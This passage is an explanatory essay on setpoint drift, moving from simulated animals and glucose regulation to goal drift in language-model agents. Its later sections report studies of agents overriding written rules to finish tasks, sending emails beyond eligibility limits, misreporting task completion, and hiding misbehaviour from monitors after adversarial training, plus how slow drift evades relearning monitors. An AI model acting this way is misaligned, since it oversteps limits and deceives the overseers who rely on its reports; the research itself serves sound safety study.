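With $d = 0.02$ and $k = 0.1$, an animal that forecasts nothing settles 0.2 below its setpoint, because it has to be that hungry before it eats 0.02 a step. An animal that forecasts 90% of its needs also eats 0.02 a step, but it eats 0.018 in advance and the other 0.002 in response to an error of 0.02. An animal with an exact forecast eats the full 0.02 in advance and has no error.

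The reactive animal's hunger measures its consumption, because the error multiplied by $k$ equals $d$. In the forecasting animal, that product is $d - f$, the amount by which it misjudged its needs. Its error would be zero even if it burned ten times as much, if it had predicted the increase exactly.

| Share of needs forecast | Error when $d = 0.02$ | Error when $d = 0.2$ | Consumption at which the error reaches 0.1 |
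|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 2 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 99% | 0.002 | 0.02 | 1 |
| All | 0 | 0 | None |

An error of 2 is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1, so the reactive animal would starve at the higher rate. The others survive, and the better they forecast, the less an observer can tell from their error what they are doing.

The animal's own activity could easily cause the tenfold increase. Suppose searching for food burns a share $w$ of everything the animal eats, on top of the 0.02 it needs to live. Its total consumption is then $0.02/(1-w)$. When food is close by, $w$ is near zero and the animal eats about 0.02 a step. If food becomes so scarce that $w$ reaches 0.9, the animal has to eat 0.2 a step, of which 0.18 fuels the search. Its own eating may make food scarcer, so that each increase in consumption leads to another. The error stays at zero as long as the forecast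 includes the food burned in searching.

The error also stays at zero up to the limit of what the animal can do. If the animal can eat at most 0.25 a step, it can just meet its needs when $w$ is 0.92. At 0.94 it would need to eat 0.33, so it loses 0.005 of energy a step. The error reaches 0.1 after 20 steps, and a monitor that waits another 50 steps before sounding an alarm does so when energy is down to 0.35.

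### Acting on cues and plans

Real bodies also prepare for needs in advance. *Islet β cell mass in diabetes and how it relates to function* (Weir and Bonner-Weir, 2013) describes how insulin starts to act on the liver before a meal raises blood glucose. Nerve signals from the brain and hormones from the gut prompt the pancreas to release it early.

Other forecasts regulate the body through behaviour. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) describes a hierarchy of ways to control the body's state, from reflexes such as sweating to deliberate acts such as seeking shelter or buying an umbrella. Buying the umbrella costs money, but the owner's body temperature stays the same as if it had never rained.

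Still others work by moving a setpoint, as in the model Keramati and Gutkin describe. *Allostatic Self-efficacy* gives the example of a person who expects to meet someone hostile. The person's hormonal and cardiovascular setpoints shift temporarily beforehand so that the body is ready to fight or run.

Tschantz and colleagues (2022) simulated a purely reactive controller, one whose forecasts move its setpoint, and one whose forecasts guide its actions directly. They worked within active inference, the theory behind Khan and Lowe's agent. According to *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (2024), the simplest agent compared signals from its body with a setpoint and responded by reflex when its body's state changed. The second tied the setpoint to what it inferred about its surroundings, which allowed simple anticipatory action. The third made plans by predicting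 how far its body temperature would depart from a preferred value of zero on the model's scale and choosing its actions accordingly.

The second and third agents can both act before anything disturbs their bodies. When a cue moves the second agent's setpoint, a sensitive monitor might detect the brief error. The planning agent's setpoint never moves, and its temperature doesn't either if its predictions are good. The formula above describes the planning agent, with $f$ close to $d$.

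These simulations also produced a change in the setpoint that looks more like drift. Each agent weighted its expectation about its body and its sensory signals by how precise it took each to be. When the expectation was too imprecise, the agent revised its belief about the setpoint instead of adjusting its body. In the simplest network of this kind, the belief settles at the precision-weighted average of the two. If the agent expects a temperature of 0, senses 2 and treats its senses as nine times as precise, the belief settles at 1.8. The discrepancy between expected and sensed temperature falls from 2 to 0.2, although the body has not cooled. This resembles the yielding setpoint of the earlier model, and it arises in the same architecture that makes anticipation possible.

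### Learning the forecast from past hunger

An animal without cues or plans can still arrive at an exact forecast. It only has to raise $f$ slightly whenever it is hungry and lower it whenever it is overfed:

$$f' = \eta e.$$

The forecast stops changing only when the error is zero, whatever the value of $d$. Engineers call this integral feedback because $f$ adds up all the errors so far.

With $\eta = 0.0005$, a sudden doubling of consumption from 0.02 to 0.04 raises the error to about 0.18. The error takes some 150 steps to fall back below 0.1, so a monitor that waits 50 steps raises an alarm. If consumption instead grows by 0.00001 a step, the forecast rises as fast as consumption once the error reaches $0.00001/0.0005 = 0.02$. Consumption can then rise from 0.02 to 0.2 over 18,000 steps while the error stays at or below 0.02.

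The animal stores its accumulated errors as a number. A body can store them as tissue, by growing more of whatever corrects the error.

### How the body absorbs a loss of insulin sensitivity

Blood glucose is the best-studied case. Healthy people keep their fasting glucose within about 10% of 5 mmol/L (millimoles per litre), although their sensitivity to insulin, the hormone that lowers glucose, varies almost tenfold. Karin, Swisa and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamical compensation in physiological circuits*, explain this with three equations, adapted from an earlier model by Topp and colleagues:

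$$G' = u_0 + u(t) - (C + S I)\,G$$
$$I' = p\,\beta\,\rho(G) - \gamma I$$
$$\beta' = \beta\,h(G)$$

The first equation describes glucose, $G$. The body produces it at rate $u_0$, and meals add $u(t)$. The tissues remove some without insulin, at rate $C$, and the rest in proportion to the insulin level $I$ and their sensitivity to insulin, $S$. The second equation describes insulin. Beta cells in the pancreas release it in an amount that depends on their total functional mass $\beta$, the output per cell $p$ and a function $\rho(G)$ that rises with glucose. The body clears insulin at rate $\gamma$. These two loops work over minutes to hours.

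The third equation describes beta-cell mass, which changes slowly. The mass grows when glucose is above a level $G_0$, shrinks when it is below, and holds steady only at $G_0$, where $h(G_0) = 0$. Growth therefore continues until fasting glucose returns to $G_0$.

Suppose $S$ halves while $\beta$ and $I$ both double. The first equation is unchanged, because half the sensitivity times twice the insulin gives the same product. Every term in the second and third equations doubles, so both still hold. Glucose therefore follows exactly the same curve as before, for any sequence of meals.

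But the doubling takes time. The table shows how fasting levels change over time in the model, with the paper's values for $C$, $S$ and $\rho$, a setpoint of 5 mmol/L and an assumed starting insulin level of 10 microunits per millilitre.

| | Before | Once insulin has responded | Once beta cells have adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin sensitivity (relative) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Beta-cell mass (relative) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
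| Insulin | 10 | 14 | 20 |
| Glucose, mmol/L | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.0 |

In the middle column, the fast loop has raised insulin as far as the existing cells allow, but glucose is still a third too high. Karin and colleagues estimate that full adaptation takes days to months. At their cell turnover rates of below 1% a day, a doubling would take at least ten weeks.

They call this dynamical compensation, to distinguish it from the weaker property of exact adaptation. A system with exact adaptation returns to the same resting level after one of its parameters changes, but it may respond to the next disturbance faster, more slowly or more strongly than before. The animal with the learned forecast has only exact adaptation. If $k$ falls, its resting error is still zero, but it takes longer to make up for a missed meal. With dynamical compensation, the entire response stays the same, so a doctor who gave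 the patient a sugary drink and measured only glucose would see the same response as before the parameter changed.

Measurements in people broadly agree with the model. Karin and colleagues cite 24-hour recordings from 1988 in which obese, insulin-resistant people had glucose profiles similar to those of people of normal weight. The two groups' insulin profiles were also similar after each was divided by that group's fasting insulin level, as the model predicts. But these are group averages, which could hide much variation between individuals.

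The doubling of beta-cell mass is also a simplification. Weir and Bonner-Weir report that obese people without diabetes had 20% to 40% more beta-cell mass than lean people, a much smaller increase than in insulin-resistant mice. Much of the compensation in humans presumably comes from each cell secreting more insulin. The algebra still holds, because Karin and colleagues define $\beta$ as functional mass, which can grow through better function as well as through more cells.

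Weir and Bonner-Weir describe considerable debate about what prompts the beta cells to compensate when nobody can detect a rise in glucose. They favour very efficient feedback from glucose itself, perhaps through changes too subtle to measure, while other researchers look for a signal from the liver. The model makes the glucose explanation more plausible. Suppose insulin sensitivity halved over ten years. With the growth rates that Karin and colleagues give, and ignoring meals, glucose would need to run only about 0.02 mmol/L above its setpoint for the beta cells to compensate, which a routine blood test would not detect.

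### What glucose alone cannot determine

Karin and colleagues defined dynamical compensation as a property of a system whose output does not depend on some parameter. Villaverde and Banga (2017), in *Dynamical compensation and structural identifiability of biological models*, object that this definition describes structural unidentifiability, a property modellers had already named and regard as a defect. A parameter is structurally unidentifiable if different values of it produce the same output, so no experiment that measures only that output can determine its value. Sontag independently made the same objection.

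They worry that two different situations fit the original definition. In one, a patient's insulin sensitivity halves and the beta cells adapt over several months. In the other, the patient doesn't change, but a modeller enters half the true sensitivity and twice the true output per cell, and the two errors cancel. The glucose curve is identical in both cases, so we can't tell from it whether the beta cells have adapted or the modeller has made errors. The errors matter because the model then predicts twice the patient's real insulin level.

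Villaverde and Banga went through 28 versions of the glucose model, varying what an observer measures and which parameters are unknown. When both $S$ and $p$ are unknown, the results are:

| Measured | Sensitivity, $S$ | Output per cell, $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose | Hidden | Hidden |
| Beta-cell mass | Hidden | Hidden |
| Glucose and beta-cell mass | Hidden | Hidden |
| Insulin, with or without glucose | Found | Hidden |
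| Insulin and beta-cell mass | Found | Found |

If the observer already knows $p$, then measuring either insulin or beta-cell mass is enough to find $S$. Glucose alone never is.

Requiring that the parameter be known would repair the definition, but modellers usually have to estimate their parameters. Villaverde and Banga therefore propose a definition that applies to one particular output and one particular parameter. After the parameter changes, that output must return to its old resting level, and from the new resting state it must respond to every input exactly as it did from the old one. An observer may still be able to work out the parameter from other outputs. Under this definition, glucose shows dynamical compensation in all 28 versions, including those in which the observer can work out the sensitivity. That seems right, because whether a body compensates shouldn't depend on which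 blood tests are done.

Karin, Alon and Sontag proposed their own fix, which requires that the parameter can't be determined from the output at steady state but can be determined from other variables or from the output away from steady state. Villaverde and Banga dispute one of their examples, in which someone who knows $p$ could find the sensitivity from glucose readings taken away from steady state. In Villaverde and Banga's simulation, two patients have the same glucose readings throughout, although one has a third of the other's sensitivity and three times the initial insulin and beta-cell mass. The readings still match when the sensitivity suddenly halves partway through.

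The objection is correct, but it concerns the absolute value of the sensitivity. Glucose jumps in both simulated patients when their sensitivity halves. Someone who knew the model and was watching at the time could infer the halving without knowing the original value, which may be enough for monitoring. But the evidence disappears once the beta cells have compensated, and it hardly appears if sensitivity declines slowly enough for them to keep pace.

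Villaverde and Banga also suggest that when regular measurement of beta-cell mass is impractical, an observer can treat it as constant, use one old measurement and monitor insulin. This is reasonable over a day but would be misleading over the months in which compensation happens. The observer would see insulin double, assume the mass of cells was unchanged and conclude that each cell had become twice as productive.

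They argue more generally that if a parameter has no effect on a model's output, modellers should consider it meaningless and ideally remove it, rather than interpret the lack of effect as biological robustness. That is sensible advice for someone who will only ever measure glucose. But the insulin-resistant patient's pancreas does secrete twice as much insulin, and a model without the parameter could not explain why the pancreas eventually fails.

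### When glucose finally rises

Weir and Bonner-Weir divide the course of diabetes into five stages. In the first, the beta cells secrete more insulin and glucose stays normal. Most people with insulin resistance never develop type 2 diabetes. In the second stage, the cells no longer secrete quite enough, and glucose settles a little above normal. This stage can be stable for a long time, since only about 5% of people with impaired glucose tolerance progress to type 2 diabetes each year.

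The higher glucose level also seems to harm the beta cells that control it. When researchers injected glucose into people whose fasting level was between 4.5 and 5.6 mmol/L, insulin spiked within minutes. The spike was much smaller in people above that range and was gone by 6.4 mmol/L. In the unstable third stage, this damage raises glucose, which causes more damage, and glucose quickly reaches the fourth stage, at 9 to 17 mmol/L. The fifth stage, typical of type 1 diabetes, involves a severe loss of beta cells.

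Fasting glucose is therefore a late warning sign, much as energy was for the animal near the limit of what it could eat. Insulin by itself is hard to interpret, because the same output from the beta cells can be normal or inadequate depending on the person's sensitivity to insulin, as Dietrich, Abood and colleagues (2024) point out in *A novel simple disposition index (SPINA‐DI) from fasting insulin and glucose concentration*.

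Karin and colleagues draw on Topp's model to describe how this regulation can fail. Insulin sensitivity may drop faster than the beta cells can multiply. Glucose can then rise past the level at which it becomes toxic to them. Above that level, more glucose kills more cells than are replaced, so the feedback that used to correct high glucose raises it further. Alternatively, beta cells may die faster than the body replaces them at every glucose level, as may happen in type 1 diabetes, until none are left.

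The third route is a change in the setpoint, $G_0$, which is the glucose level at which beta cells form and die at equal rates. A change in either rate moves $G_0$, and the circuit then holds glucose at the new level. Karin and colleagues calculate that even a 50% change in beta cell production would move the setpoint by less than 10%, because cell death drops steeply around 5 mmol/L.

They add that some changes alter the glucose response to a meal while fasting glucose stays normal. The model compensates for changes in insulin sensitivity and insulin output per cell, but not for changes in how fast the body clears insulin or produces glucose. A mismatch between insulin resistance in the liver and in the muscles also distorts the response. A glucose test after a sugary drink would detect these effects, which a fasting test misses.

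The same circuit can thus undergo both compensation, which changes the resources needed to hold the same target, and setpoint drift, which changes the target itself. The table also includes the foraging animal, whose consumption grew tenfold. The figures for the raised setpoint come from the growth rates that Karin and colleagues published, which give an original setpoint of about 5.4 mmol/L.

| | Internal error | Target gap | Effort |
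|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin sensitivity halves and beta cells compensate | 0 | 0 | Insulin doubles |
| Beta-cell production halves and the setpoint rises to 5.9 mmol/L | 0 | −0.5 mmol/L | Insulin falls by about 10% |
| The animal forecasts a tenfold rise in consumption | 0 | 0 | Food eaten rises tenfold |

The foraging animal is working correctly, and its goal is unchanged. It still holds its energy at 0.7, as its designers intended, but it now strips food from its surroundings ten times as fast, which they may not have intended.

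## Goal drift in language-model agents

The simulated animal's setpoint is a number, but a language-model agent's goal is usually a sentence. A model such as GPT or Claude chooses each of the agent's actions by writing text, and the goal is normally in the system prompt, the instructions that the model reads first. Researchers can measure the target gap by comparing the agent's behaviour with the stated goal. It is much harder to tell how much of the gap comes from a changed goal and how much from poor pursuit of the original one.

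### The stock-trading tests

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put models in charge of a simulated investment fund. In each run, the system prompt gave the agent one goal, either to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in or to maximise profit. Each stock suited only one of these goals, so the agent could not serve both. Over 30 trading quarters, the agent received stakeholder emails and news stories in favour of the competing goal, but no instruction to adopt it. Once it began buying stocks that suited the competing goal, it also received news stories praising the change.

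The researchers scored drift through action by comparing the share of an agent's budget that went into stocks suited to its goal with the share in a run without pressure. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the score was 0.2. In other tests the agent first had to pursue the competing goal, for example by building up the fund's assets before turning to emissions. For these tests the researchers also scored drift through inaction, meaning the extra share of the final portfolio that the agent left in stocks it should have sold.

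Both scores measure a target gap, but the original target is the same model's behaviour without pressure, which may already fall short of the instruction. Any improvement on that baseline scores zero, so random variation alone gives a positive average. If half the runs were 0.1 better than the baseline and half were 0.1 worse, the average score would be 0.05.

The four models are from 2024. When the prompt only stated the goal, their action scores under pressure ended between 0.51 and 0.93 for the profit goal and between 0.25 and 0.37 for the emissions goal. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from the profit goal, with scores above 0.9. Telling the agent that this was its only goal and that it should completely ignore the other one reduced drift significantly in every case.

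That wording was not enough to prevent drift when agents had to switch goals. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing the first goal. Claude 3.5 Haiku nearly always bought the right stocks after the switch but increasingly failed to sell the wrong ones as the first phase grew longer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an action score of zero in all 240 runs. Its one notable failure was an inaction score of 0.72 after a first phase of 64 quarters, with pressure added.

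Arike and colleagues tested why a longer first phase might cause more drift. Most of the drift disappeared when they replaced that phase with a single token repeated to the same length. The trend also disappeared when they emptied the agent's context (the text it could see) but left its portfolio unchanged. When they replaced the agent's own earlier replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of strings. The models seemed to be continuing the pattern of their past behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

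This resembles Barlas and Yasarcan's simulated staff, whose goal moved towards their own past performance. But an agent that copies random strings also gets a high drift score, even though it has not adopted a new goal.

### Inherited drift

Newer models mostly resist this kind of pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the stock-trading tests with GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The last two were tested both with and without extended reasoning. The drift score is the share of the fund in the wrong stocks at each step, with uninvested money counting half, so an agent that recovers can return to zero. With profit as the goal, all the newer models stayed at about zero for 30 steps, while GPT-4o mini drifted.

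Menon and colleagues then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 steps and had the newer models take over, with its messages and trades in their context. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued the drift and generally made it worse. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

Recovery was harder when the inherited history included a change of goal. In that history, GPT-4o mini spent 32 steps on emissions, then another ten in which it should have been pursuing profit. Of the models that took over, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a score of zero within ten steps. Most of the others identified the right goal and put new money into profitable stocks but kept the old investments, so they seem to have had the right goal without fully acting on it.

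In another test, Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt halfway through, changing the goal from profit to emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. With reasoning, Claude usually switched, and in one run it wrote that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate". Changing the setpoint in Khan's program immediately changes the error that drives the agent, but changing the goal in a prompt may not change what a model pursues.

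The drift score measures how far an agent departs from its instruction, so a low score can mean that the agent followed a bad one. In a second simulation, agents were instructed to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in an emergency-room queue, whatever their medical condition. Most of the newer models kept to the instruction while messages reported deaths and complaints.

A model's training can also lead it to drift from its instructions. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents a series of 12 tasks and a standing instruction that favoured one value over another, while comments in the code favoured the other value. When the instruction favoured efficiency and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini broke the instruction increasingly often, and in every run by the ninth task. When the two values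 were swapped, it hardly drifted. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar asymmetry when the instruction favoured convenience over security, but Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy.

GPT-5 mini's behaviour looks like the pull towards a baseline in Khan's model. Training has given GPT-5 mini a preference for security, the prompt pushes it away from that preference, and the comments help it return. An operator who wrote the prompt would call this return drift, while a developer who trained GPT-5 mini to protect security might call it recovery. The target gap depends on whether the operator's or the developer's target is treated as the original.

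### Longer tasks and more realistic pressure

The longest test of recent models found almost no drift. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 3D browser games from scratch, which took around a thousand model calls per game. A language model reviewed samples of each agent's operations and judged that 99.7% of GPT-6.1 Sol's, 100% of GPT-6 Astra's and 96.1% of Kimi K3's still served the task. Kimi K3's lowest figure on the largest games was 84.5%, but that was in the first quarter of the work, when forgetting was least likely.

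Nothing in these tasks pushed the models toward a different goal, so the results don't show how they would respond to pressure. The reviewer also counted changes approved along the way as part of the goal, so the score's baseline moved. Measured against its first plan instead, GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence on the largest games fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter. Bai and colleagues attribute nearly all of the drop to work that still served the task, typically additions approved after the agent wrote the plan. That seems reasonable, but it depends on someone having the authority to approve the additions. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), testers still lack a standard criterion for distinguishing goal drift from acceptable adaptation.

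Ordinary workplace pressure can cause serious failures when an agent's goal is poorly specified. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) simulated a Hong Kong asset management firm where an agent running on a DeepSeek model had to email a quarterly update to eligible clients. Only 14 of 415 contacts qualified, but a manager sent six increasingly insistent messages asking for more recipients. When the system prompt stated the three eligibility conditions, the agent emailed ineligible people in two or four of 15 runs (the paper gives both figures). When the prompt said only that the agent helped with client communications, it emailed ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs, once contacting 220 people.

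In all 15 runs, the agent ran at least one search that ignored a condition, even though the conditions were in the prompt. A wide search can be harmless, since the agent may reject the results. But a monitor that checked only the emails would miss most of the runs in which the agent searched beyond its instructions.

Researchers disagree about how gradual drift is. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as building up through actions that each look plausible, which makes it hard to catch in real time. But in Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business, *The Horizon Gap* (2026) finds high variance instead of smooth decay. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs in which it suddenly falls into a loop and rarely recovers. A steadily sliding setpoint would be a poor model of those runs.

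### Losing the commitment and losing the object

Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, distinguishes commitment drift from binding drift. In commitment drift, the goal has disappeared from the text that guides the agent. An agent told to close a customer's account, for example, might become absorbed in tidying the customer database and never close the account. In binding drift, the goal is still in the text, but the agent has lost track of which object it refers to, so it might close the account of another customer with the same name.

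Commitment drift is like erasing a thermostat's setting. Binding drift is like leaving the setting at 20 °C but connecting the thermostat to a sensor in a neighbour's flat. The thermostat could then hold its reading at 20 °C while its own room froze.

Arjmandi tested the distinction with an agent that plays puzzle games. Ordinary code keeps the agent's records, and the language model can only propose goals, hypotheses and actions. One switch removes the store that holds the agent's current plan, and another removes a display that links each goal to the object it concerns. In every condition, the program also computes the plan the complete system would have made, without showing it to the model. It then scores the model's actions against that plan.

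The agent never abandoned the plan when it had the plan store. Without the store, it abandoned the plan at essentially every step where the score applied, and binding errors stayed at zero. However, the agent without the store was scored against a plan it could not see, so the result shows that the model did not arrive at the same plan by itself, not that it forgot a commitment. The result also comes from one game with three runs per condition, and one of the runs without the store produced no score.

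There is less evidence for the binding half of the distinction. Removing the display caused no binding errors. Arjmandi thinks this is because program code, not the model, checks which object each action hits. That may be right, but the experiment still never produced the second kind of drift. The agent also completed no game levels in 52 valid runs, so the experiment does not show how either failure affects success.

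*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides better evidence that agents can lose a commitment. When an agent's history grows too long, the software that runs it often replaces the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. Chen gave seven models a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then a long stretch of other work, and then asked them to do something the rule forbade. No model broke the rule with the full history in view, but after one compaction they broke it in 30% of runs. Models that were never given the rule did the forbidden thing in 47% of runs, so compaction removed most of the rule's effect.

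In 81 compacted runs, the agents never broke the rule in the 18 where the summary mentioned it, but broke it in 40% of the 63 where the summary omitted it. Violations depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. When Chen's software restored the rule after each compaction, violations returned to zero.

When an agent's text loses a rule, the agent follows the text it still has, and a check of its actions against that text finds nothing wrong. This is the closest parallel in language models to a setpoint that moves without triggering an alarm. However, anyone who kept a copy of the original rule can easily detect the loss.

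Some goals survive compaction because training has built them into the model. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules but by only 6 points for safety norms that models often follow anyway, such as refusing to disclose a customer's social security number.

An agent may break a rule even when it has the rule in view. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, gave 12 open models office tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule in an internal document. Instructions to keep going until the task was done raised the violation rate from 32.2% to 43.6%. In 89% of a sample of violations that occurred only with those instructions, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. The agents most often cited the user's goal as their reason for overriding the rule. They remembered the task and put finishing it ahead of a limit on how to do it.

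### An outer loop that can revise the goal

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* proposes to control drift with the two-level architecture described earlier. Its inner loop puts the original task back into the agent's context every 20 to 50 steps, along with lists of completed, pending and failing requirements. This should help with the kind of forgetting that Chen measured. If the same requirements keep failing over several checks, the slower outer loop reformulates the goal, breaks it into different subgoals or asks a human to decide.

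The design adapts an idea from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. In his account, a system that leaves its fixed limits changes its behavior until it is back inside them. The proposal's outer loop can change the limits themselves. Changing a goal because the agent keeps missing it is what Meadows called drift to low performance. Suppose a coding agent has to pass ten tests and keeps failing one. If the outer loop moves the setpoint by dropping that test from the goal, the list of failures becomes empty and the pressure to fix the program disappears.

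The proposal warns that an agent that revises its goals in response to experience may drift from its intended objective. It recommends maintaining the goal and revising it in two separate loops. This limits how often the goal changes, but not how far. It would be safer to send each revision to a human, or to compare the revised goal with the original specification, which the design already stores. The proposal is a position paper and reports no experiments on whether the two loops work.

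The outer loop also responds only to recorded failures. For a coding agent, software tests can record them. In other work, the agent may have to judge its own progress, and the outer loop then depends on what the agent reports.

### Do drifting agents report that they are on target?

A deviation monitor measures an internal error signal, but a language model need not have one, because nothing in its design requires a stored setpoint or a signal that, like hunger, grows with distance from the goal. Arike and colleagues study only behaviour and make no claims about internal states. The closest substitute for measuring the setpoint is to ask the agent what its goal is.

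At the end of each run in the goal-switching tests, the researchers asked the agent to state the goal it was generally following, and another model classified the answer. The models that drifted more also stated a changed goal more often. Without pressure, they nearly always described a mixture of the two goals, while under pressure some named the competing goal outright. Comparing the answer with the original instruction would therefore often have revealed the drift.

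Unlike the other models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated a changed goal, even in the test where its inaction score reached 0.72. An observer who relied on its answers would have missed the drift.

Menon and colleagues similarly found that, with the original wording of the strong prompt, agents often wrote messages suggesting they were following the assigned goal while their scores showed some drift. The prompt didn't clearly tell them to sell old investments as well as choose new ones, so some agents may have been following the goal as they understood it. A clearer prompt removed the drift in GPT-5-mini but made little difference to most of the other models.

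One transcript comes closer to showing an agent that is satisfied but whose target has changed. Qwen3-235B took over from GPT-4o mini after the emissions phase had ended. Its only goal should then have been profit, but it reported that the fund's emissions were below "our target" of 100 million tons and planned to reduce them further. That target came from the emissions phase. Menon and colleagues give this as an example and don't report how common such statements were.

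Other studies have found agents that misreport their work. According to Lee and colleagues, agents often failed to disclose in their final reports that they had broken a rule. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a two-week trial by Shapira and colleagues in which some agents reported a task as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. *MCAIR* (2026) calls this failure "agent completion unfaithfulness" and defines it as a final report that claims more than the agent's actions support. By contrast, an agent whose goal had drifted could describe its actions accurately and still be wrong about whether it had succeeded.

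No one seems to have directly measured how often that happens. To test it, researchers would need to ask each agent at the end of its run what its goal is and how close it is to meeting that goal. They could then see whether agents with a large target gap report a small one.

### Correcting only the drift that someone detects

In 2026 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that correcting only detected drift can leave undetected drift in place. This can happen without the agents intending it. Suppose 1,000 agents have drifted, half in ways that a monitor detects 90% of the time and half in ways it detects 10% of the time. After each check, developers correct every agent the monitor has flagged. On average, the first check leaves 500 drifted agents uncorrected, and 450 of them have drifted in the ways that are harder to detect.

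| | Easy to detect | Hard to detect | Alarms at the next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| After one round | 50 | 450 | 90 |
| After two rounds | 5 | 405 | 45 |

After two rounds, the number of alarms has fallen by 91%, but 41% of the agents are still drifting, nearly all of them in ways the monitor rarely detects. In the simulated animals, a deviation monitor would likewise catch setpoints that moved suddenly and miss those that moved slowly.

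The argument assumes that some kinds of drift are consistently harder to detect than others. If every drifting agent had the same chance of detection at each check, repeated checks would eventually find nearly all of them. The argument also assumes that correcting one agent does nothing for the rest, which is often false when drift has a common cause. For example, Chen's software restores the rule after every compaction, even if no one has noticed a violation, and stating the eligibility conditions helped Voroshilov's agent before it had done anything wrong.

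Another objection is that correction in this example does no harm. The number of agents with hard-to-detect drift falls from 500 to 405, so developers are better off correcting the drift they find than ignoring it. But they may wrongly take the fall in alarms as a measure of the fall in drift. They could avoid this by also auditing a random sample of agents that set off no alarm, provided the audit can detect drift that the monitor misses.

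Correcting drift can do harm if it creates new, hidden drift. This could happen if developers train a model against the monitor, because the training would reward any change that avoids an alarm, including one that only hides the behaviour. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor that read models' written reasoning caught nearly all naive misbehaviour, but almost none after adversarial optimisation. Observing behaviour alone may not reveal hidden drift either. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a capable system with the wrong objective may still behave well because good behaviour is useful to it.

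Drift must also outlast the run in which it arose to accumulate over many rounds. Much of the drift in these experiments would disappear if a new run started from the original prompt, because it depends on the text in the agent's context. It can persist if the next agent inherits the old history, as in Menon and colleagues' tests, or a summary that has lost a rule, as in Chen's.

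## How a moved setpoint can be detected

An observer auditing an agent that has set off no alarm has to measure something besides the agent's internal error. The most direct check is to compare the agent's current setpoint with its original one.

Suppose the monitor already receives the simulated animal's error, $e$. With one extra sensor for stored energy, $x$, it can calculate the setpoint, because $s = x + e$. The hungry animal in the first section had an energy of 0.5 and an error of 0.2, which gives a setpoint of 0.7. The animal with the moved setpoint had the same energy and no error, which gives 0.5. Comparing these with the stored original of 0.7 shows that only the second setpoint has moved, by 0.2. If each sensor can be wrong by 0.01, the calculated setpoint can be wrong by 0.02, but this inaccuracy doesn't grow over time as it does in a running total of errors.

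Energy by itself would show that both animals were short, but not which of them had stopped wanting food.

Comparing setpoints detects drift of any speed once the setpoint has moved far enough, but it also flags useful adaptation. In *[Social] Allostasis*, the agents with movable energy setpoints outlived the others, yet a monitor that tolerated a shift of 0.15 would raise an alarm whenever a burst of stress pushed a setpoint from 0.7 to its floor of 0.5. Waiting helps with a single burst, because the pull towards the baseline brings the setpoint back within tolerance after about 288 steps. Frequent stress could keep it low for much longer. Whether that counts as drift depends on whether a low setpoint is good for the agent in those conditions, which comparing setpoints can't show.

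An observer can instead store a different target for each situation. A doctor expects higher blood pressure during a run than at rest, so a raised setpoint is cause for alarm in a resting patient but not in someone running. This method requires a record of what the agent was doing, and someone has to decide in advance which setpoints each situation justifies.

The stored record also has to include every parameter that can move. Khan's social agents adjust the stress level at which they become aggressive and the weight they give to rank when choosing partners. A monitor that stored only the energy setpoint would miss both changes.

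### Baselines that follow the agent

Many monitors learn what is normal from recent data instead of keeping an original target. Equipment ages and environments change, so an old baseline would eventually produce constant false alarms. The drawback is that a slow drift becomes part of what counts as normal.

Suppose a monitor tracks the animal whose setpoint falls by 0.0005 a step, and raises an alarm when the setpoint is more than 0.1 from its baseline. If the baseline is the average setpoint over the last $W$ steps, it lags the current setpoint by half a window. With a drift of $r$ a step, the distance between them settles at $rW/2$. For a window of 200 steps this is 0.05, which is too small to raise the alarm.

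| Baseline | Distance from setpoint after 1,000 steps | When the alarm sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original setpoint | 0.50 | After 200 steps |
| Average of all setpoints since the start | 0.25 | After 400 steps |
| Average of the last 200 setpoints | 0.05 | Never |

A monitor detects half of the setpoint's movement if it keeps its old data, but only the most recent part if it discards them, however far the setpoint has moved.

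In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tested whether an attacker could exploit this kind of relearning in an industrial plant. Their detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses sensor readings and then reconstructs them. It raised an alarm when the reconstruction was too far from the readings. They retrained it regularly, using only new data that had raised no alarm.

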